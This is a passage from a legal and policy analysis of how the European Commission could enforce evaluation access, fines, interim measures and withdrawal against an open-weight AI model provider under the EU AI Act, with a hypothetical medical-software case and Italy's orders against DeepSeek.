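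This wording would not cover private copies inside a bank or hospital. Neither it nor a broader law would be of much use against a criminal who hides a modified model.

#### What it would cost

Suppose that a host needs three working days to answer a request about its settings. Asking about all 400 endpoints separately would take:

400 × 3 = 1,200 working days

That is between five and six years of one person's work, not counting the time the AI Office would need to read the answers. Asking about only the 30 endpoints in the earlier sample would take 90 working days. A duty to provide a test copy would cost more, because the host would have to reserve an eight-chip server. At the rental price assumed earlier, that would cost $10,752 for two weeks. The Commission could reasonably pay this, since the host may have done nothing wrong.

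Confidentiality is a more serious concern. A host's machines may hold its customers' conversations, and its serving software may give it a speed advantage over its competitors. Using a separate copy without customer data would protect the conversations. To protect the software, the AI Office could test the copy remotely and inspect the code only if the tests revealed a difference it could not explain. The rules on the provider's access to the file would also need to cover documents that hosts were compelled to supply.

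Some hosts might respond by dropping open-weight models or refusing EU customers. Small companies would have the most reason to do so, which would leave more of the market to large cloud companies and to the providers' own APIs. The risk depends on the design. A rare request for settings would probably drive few companies away, but unannounced inspections might drive away more. It also matters that BSA, whose members include several large hosts, made the proposal.

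A voluntary template with payment for test copies is the sensible first step, and the Commission can offer it to hosts now. If hosts with suspicious endpoints regularly refuse, the Commission will have evidence it now lacks to support an amendment.

### A case with medical software

Suppose a Dutch inference company serves an altered copy of the example model to a German firm. The firm's software reads radiology reports and suggests which patients a doctor should see first. The host has compressed the weights and fine-tuned the model on 10 billion tokens of clinical text, which is far too little for the host to become a provider. After the host updates its copy, the software begins to rank some urgent patients too low.

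The German authority responsible for medical devices can act immediately, because the software is a medical device already covered by EU device law. Article 93 of the Medical Device Regulation also lets it inspect a manufacturer's suppliers and subcontractors, and the inference company is arguably one of these. The German authority cannot enter premises in the Netherlands, but it can ask its Dutch counterpart for help under Articles 22 and 23 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation.

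The German authority must make all reasonable enquiries itself before asking the Dutch authority for help. The Dutch authority then has up to 30 days to supply relevant information, and must take any necessary enforcement measures without delay. The Dutch authority may refuse if the German authority has not shown why it needs the information, or if helping would substantially impair the Dutch authority's own work.

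| Who asks | Whom | For what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| German device authority | Software firm | Test results, technical documents, the host's name and the contract | Device law and the product-checking law, now |
| Software firm | Inference company | An explanation of the update and access to the previous version | Their contract, now; Article 25(4) may require an agreement on access from August 2028 |
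| German device authority | Dutch device authority | Information about the host, or an inspection | Mutual assistance, now |
| Dutch device authority | Inference company | Weight files, fine-tuning records, settings and entry to premises | Device law, now, if the company counts as a supplier |
| German device authority | AI Office | Information about the original model | Article 75(3), from August 2028 at the earliest |
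| AI Office | Example provider | Documents and access to the original model | Articles 91 and 92, now |
| AI Office | Inference company | Ordinary API access and voluntary answers | No duty on the company to answer |

The AI Office does not supervise the software, because the German firm did not develop the model. Even if it had, Article 75 leaves AI systems related to medical devices to national authorities. The firm can complain to the AI Office about the example provider but not about its host, because the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts only complaints about model providers.

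The Act's high-risk rules may not apply to this software even in August 2028. Under Article 111(2), as amended by the Omnibus, they cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. Replacing the model might count as a significant change, but a minor update by the host probably would not. If the rules never apply, the German authority will have to keep relying on device law.

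The AI Office might still learn what the Dutch inspectors find, because Article 22 of the product-checking law provides for national authorities and the Commission to exchange information. If the inspectors found that the host's fine-tuning had caused the wrong rankings, the Office would know not to blame the provider for a fault in the published weights. But the inspectors would be there to protect patients and would have no reason to check whether the clinical copy also helps people break into networks. The AI Office would have to test that through an ordinary account or ask the host for permission.

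## When access is refused or the provider cannot give it

The access decision drafted for the example model covers only machines to which the provider can lawfully give access. Even so, the AI Office may not have access by the deadline. The Commission's options then depend on why access was not given, and the provider's explanation may not be true.

### Four reasons for missing access

| Reason | How it shows | What the AI Office should record | What the provider should record |
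|---|---|---|---|
| The provider will not open what it controls | It disputes the decision, or supplies an account too restricted to use | Proof of notification; a log of each failed attempt | Its objections, with dates, and any access it offered |
| It could obtain access through a contract but does not try | It cites a confidentiality clause but has no letter asking for consent | The contract, and when the Office pointed out the relevant clause | Its request to the other company, and the reply |
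| It has no power over the host | No contract gives it a right of access | Its check for contracts and shared ownership | The licence, its contracts with hosts, and the alternatives it proposed |
| Nobody can reach it, or it has no assets in the EU | Letters come back, or it denies that EU law applies | Every delivery attempt; evidence that it supplies the EU | Its contact details and its representative's mandate |

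A refusal can look like a technical fault. If the Commission's API account keeps timing out while paying customers get fast answers, a general fault is unlikely. The AI Office can check this by sending the same requests through an ordinary account at the same time.

The draft decision requires the provider to send the AI Office its request for a cloud company's consent, which makes it easier to catch a provider that does not try to get consent. A provider that cannot produce this request has breached the decision, whatever the cloud company would have answered. If the provider has no power over a host, the AI Office should correct its list of hosting infrastructure instead of pursuing a fine.

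The provider should also check that its documents count as received. Under Article 14 of the Implementing Regulation, the European Commission treats a digital file as not received if it is unusable or contains malware. Transcripts of the example model's hacking tests may well include working attack code, so the provider should agree with the Commission on a safe way to send them. If the Commission rejects a file, it must give the provider a chance to fix the problem.

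### How large the fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a model provider on grounds that include failing to give access for an evaluation and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider that falsely denies having a contract with a host could therefore be fined for the lie as well as for the missing access. In each case, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

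The maximum is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

- Turnover of €400 million: 3 per cent is €12 million, so the ceiling is €15 million.
- Turnover of €2 billion: 3 per cent is €60 million, so the ceiling is €60 million.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Article 101 has no lower ceiling for small companies, so a provider with a turnover of €3 million could in theory be fined €15 million, five times its turnover. The Commission would have trouble defending such a fine as proportionate.

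The maximum fine depends on whose turnover counts. Suppose the company with €400 million in turnover belongs to a group with €2 billion. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, fines under the Act depend on group turnover, which would raise the maximum from €15 million to €60 million. But Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", so a subsidiary could argue that only its own counts. This question does not arise if the parent company is itself the provider, as when it releases a model that a subsidiary trained for it.

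When setting a fine within the ceiling, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and the principles of proportionality and appropriateness. It must also consider any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or a code of practice. Article 101 has no scale of fines, so the Commission will have to explain the amounts of its first fines without a precedent.

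Public weights can also affect how serious a refusal is. They could justify a lower fine if the provider refused the AI Office only an API account for testing the bare model, but not if it withheld the version from before safety training.

### Is impossibility a defence?

EU law recognises that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but the courts apply this principle strictly. In the leading case, the Commission found that an Italian exemption from a municipal property tax was unlawful state aid but did not order Italy to recover the money, because Italian land and tax databases lacked the necessary information. A Montessori school challenged this and won in 2018, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuals the Commission’s decision not to order recovery* (2018) explains.

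The Court of Justice confirmed that an order is invalid if it is objectively and absolutely impossible to carry out from the moment the Commission adopts it. But the difficulties must be real, and there must be no other way to comply, even in part. The Commission had not looked for alternatives. The Court also held that a member state cannot rely on difficulties caused by its own acts or omissions if it has taken no real steps and suggested no other method.

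Lexxion's *Judicial Challenges to Recovery of Incompatible State Aid* reports that governments always plead absolute impossibility when the Commission sues them for not recovering state aid, but seldom prove it. The Court rejected such claims again in November 2025.

A decision ordering the example provider to open all 400 independent endpoints would probably be invalid under this case law, because the provider has no right to open them. A provider that only cited its cloud contract, without asking for consent or offering a substitute, would probably fail. Providers should raise such problems during the structured dialogue, because the Court expects member states to raise theirs during the investigation and the Commission to examine their reasons carefully.

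State aid cases concern governments, which have a special duty under the treaties to cooperate with the Commission. An open-weight provider's position is closer to that of the garage in the Court of Justice's *Daimler AG v Együd Garage Gépjárműjavító és Értékesítő Kft* (2016). The Hungarian garage had advertised online as an authorised Mercedes-Benz dealer. When its contract ended, the garage asked the website to remove the claim, but the advertisement stayed up, and other sites had copied it without asking. Daimler sued the garage for trade mark infringement.

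The Court held that the garage was not liable for a website that ignored its instructions, or for independent companies that copied the advertisement on their own initiative. Only someone with direct or indirect control over the use of a trade mark can stop it. The Court added that the garage was not liable just because it might benefit financially from the copies. The example provider could make the same argument about a host that took the weights from a public repository, even if the host's service makes the model more popular.

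Unlike the garage, which never agreed to the copying, the example provider invited it by choosing the MIT licence. The Commission could argue that the provider created its own difficulty, which the Montessori judgment does not accept as an excuse. This argument is weak if the release was lawful, because the Act allows open release, encourages it through exemptions, and does not require a provider to keep control of every copy. The argument would be much stronger against a provider that cancelled a useful contract after learning that an access decision was coming.

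The provider may not need to prove that giving access was impossible to avoid a fine, because Article 101 requires intent or negligence. Suppose a marketplace would grant access only for €20 million. The provider could pay, but if it declined, promptly explained why and offered a test copy, it would hardly be negligent.

Older case law on farm trade offers some support for this more generous approach. In Case 11/70, the Court of Justice held that force majeure in the agricultural rules covered unusual events outside a trader's control whose consequences the trader could have avoided only through "excessive sacrifice". The AI Act has no force majeure clause, so the case is useful mainly as an example of how the Court has judged due care.

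### The provider's procedural rights

The provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can ask for an extension, as it can with the access deadline. The Commission may ignore a late answer.

The answer can have at most 50 pages of 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. CCIA Europe (2026) asked for a waiver in complex technical cases, but the final text has none. The limit should seldom be a problem in a dispute about access, because the logs and letters that matter most can go in the annexes.

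The provider can also request access to the file at this stage, but neither it nor its outside advisers can see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with the Board. A provider that believes the AI Office consulted the Board too late or too briefly would therefore have to ask a court to examine the record.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the period starts only when it ends, and an outright refusal probably continues until the provider gives access. If the provider gives access in June 2027, the Commission has until June 2032. If the Commission opens proceedings in June 2030, a new five-year period runs until June 2035. Further steps, such as another request for information, can restart the period again, but cannot extend it beyond June 2037.

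Time spent in the EU courts does not count towards these limits. CCIA Europe wanted the steps that restart the clock to pause it instead, but the Commission did not accept this. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and this period can also restart.

The provider can challenge any Commission decision under the Act in the EU courts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms. It can challenge the access decision without waiting for a fine. But bringing a case does not suspend the decision, so a provider that just waits for judgment risks a fine in the meantime. It should ask the court for a suspension when it brings the case. If the provider later challenges a fine, the court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

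### Can the Commission charge the provider for each day of delay?

It is doubtful that the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments on a model provider. These payments grow for every day that a company fails to comply. They would suit a refusal of access, because a rich provider might prefer a single fine to an unfavourable evaluation.

Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments once, in a sentence about fixing their amount, and the Implementing Regulation mentions them only in its rules on limitation periods. Uuk pointed out in April that, unlike the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, neither text gave grounds for imposing the payments, a procedure or a maximum. He asked the Commission to add these to the Implementing Regulation. The Commission did not, and probably could not have, because an implementing act cannot create a new penalty.

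The legislature did provide daily penalties for some AI systems. Article 75c(5), inserted by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the AI Office impose them on operators of the systems it supervises. The maximum for each day appears to be 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion:

2,000,000,000 / 365 × 0.05 ≈ €274,000 per day

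At that rate, the penalties would exceed the €60 million ceiling for a fine after about 219 days. But Article 75c(5) does not cover providers when they act as model providers. The legislature wrote detailed rules for systems in July 2026 and left the stray reference in Article 101 unchanged, which suggests it did not create the same power for models.

The Commission should therefore not threaten daily penalties in an access decision. It can instead impose a higher fine for a longer refusal. If the provider still refuses, the Commission can issue a new decision with a new deadline and fine the provider again if it disobeys. The provider might object that this punishes the same conduct twice, so the new decision should explain why the access is still necessary.

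### Measures after an evaluation

A refusal need not stop the evaluation of an open-weight model. The AI Office can test the public weights and use the results to ask for changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives
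- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level
- restricting the model's supply, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. If the example provider assessed the hacking risk badly, the Commission would need to rely on the second item, which depends on a convincing evaluation. A provider that ignores any of these requests can be fined up to the same ceiling.

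Suppose the AI Office finds that the example model helps beginners break into company networks once someone removes its refusals. The Commission could ask the provider to publish a version that is harder to alter, remove the old one from its repository and warn the marketplaces. It could also ask the provider to test its next model for the same weakness before release. These steps affect future users more than people who already have the files.

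The AI Office may first discuss measures with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. It can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if measures prove ineffective or if the systemic risk changes significantly. CCIA Europe objected that this leaves providers in permanent uncertainty. The power to reopen proceedings is hard to do without for open-weight models, because someone may publish a much more dangerous version long after the case closes.

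### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. There must also be a prima facie infringement, meaning one that appears likely on the first evidence.

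CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete this power. It argued that the AI Act and the product-checking law allow interim measures only for AI systems, that an order against a model could disrupt many products built on it, and that such measures could be technically unworkable, especially for open-source models. Uuk strongly supported the power because harm from a faulty model can spread quickly to other companies and their users. He wanted the text to expressly cover models already on the market and to allow interim measures after proceedings open. The final text includes neither change.

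CCIA Europe's legal objection is serious because the Act lets the Commission make detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and an order to stop supplying a model does not fall under either. The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction or withdrawal, so Article 5(3) merely allows it to act provisionally. There is some precedent for this in *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures although the regulation then in force did not mention them.

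The Commission should therefore cite Article 93(1)(c) in any interim order. This would also help with enforcement, because Article 101 provides for fines when a provider disobeys a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim orders.

CCIA Europe also complained that providers have no right to be heard before an interim order. Article 5(3) does not include one, but the right to be heard under Recital 164, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, applies here too. In urgent cases, the hearing can follow soon after the measure. The Commission should still offer one beforehand, even if it can allow only a day or two.

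The example provider could comply within minutes with an interim order to delete its own repository page, but it could not comply with an order to switch off copies on other people's machines. An order would achieve the most before the weights are public. Z.ai, for example, announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the files. If a provider were already selling API access to its model in the EU during such a gap, an order could prevent independent copies altogether, unless the weights leaked. An order issued a month later would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

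### What withdrawal can stop

| Where the example model is available | What the provider can do after a withdrawal order | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Its own repository page | Delete the files | Nothing there |
| Its own API | Stop the service | Nothing there |
| Two cloud marketplaces | End its contracts and ask them to stop | The marketplaces' own copies, if the MIT licence lets them carry on |
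| Copies that others have uploaded | Ask the uploader or repository to remove them | New downloads, if they decline |
| About 400 independent endpoints | Warn the companies it knows | Existing services |
| Private copies | Publish a warning | Almost all use |

Withdrawal can still reduce the risk. Large companies may drop a model that the Commission considers unsafe, and people who don't already have a copy will find it harder to get one. Over time, hosts may replace it with newer models. But someone who wants to use the model for crime has no reason to delete it, and an old model can still find weaknesses in old software.

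Deleting the official page also removes a place where hosts may look for corrections and warnings. The provider could instead keep the page and replace the files with a notice that explains the danger and links to a safer version, if there is one.

"Recall" fits downloaded weights even less well because, unlike an owner who returns a car, someone who sends back a copy of a file still has the original. The provider could challenge an order to recall every copy of the example model on the ground that compliance is impossible. The Commission should instead list actions that the provider can complete and prove, such as deleting the files, ending the API service and contacting every host it knows.

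The legislature accepted a similar limit when it banned AI systems that make intimate images without consent. Under recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus, what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends partly on how the provider released the system, with open-source release given as an example. The recital does not apply directly to Article 93, but it supports asking an open-weight provider for less than full control over existing copies.

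### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and how it used the data. According to Security Affairs' *Italy’s data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*, the two companies behind the service answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European rules did not apply to them. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* declared the companies' data processing unlawful and warned of criminal and administrative penalties if they ignored the order.

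The Garante's order barred DeepSeek from collecting, processing or storing Italian users' data until it had resolved the problems, as Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* explains. The order only partly worked. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reported that the app had disappeared from the app stores, but people who had already installed it could still use it, and the website still worked.

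The order did not cover the weights. An Italian company that ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers could continue because it sent the developer no data. DeepSeek also kept releasing models, and by April 2026 American government evaluators were testing its V4. The Garante's aim was to protect personal data, so none of this means the order failed. But the AI Office could not expect a similar order against the example provider's API to affect the 400 independent endpoints.

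DeepSeek later became more cooperative, at least with another authority. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation in June 2025 into whether the chatbot adequately warned users about false answers. According to Cordone's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, it accepted binding commitments from the same two companies on 16 December. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the investigation had closed (*Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI ‘hallucination’*). A company that at first denies that European law applies may therefore negotiate later, so the AI Office should keep trying to contact a silent provider. The commitments covered DeepSeek's chatbot but not its published weights.

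If a provider never responds and has no assets in the EU, the Commission can still fine it but may be unable to collect. National authorities can enforce the fine within the EU, for example against money that European customers owe the provider, but courts elsewhere are generally reluctant to collect another government's penalties. The Commission also cannot collect from the provider's representative, because Article 101 allows fines only against providers.

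Governments can also restrict use instead of supply. In October 2026, the United States banned DeepSeek from all federal systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Ban di DeepSeek in tutti i sistemi federali negli USA*. Blasting News' *Cina* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry objected that the ban violated an understanding between Presidents Xi and Trump. Because a government controls its own staff and machines, it can ban them from running local copies of a model as well as from using the developer's app. The EU institutions could do the same on their own computers, but Article 93 does not let the Commission order a Spanish bank or a Dutch inference company to stop running the example model.
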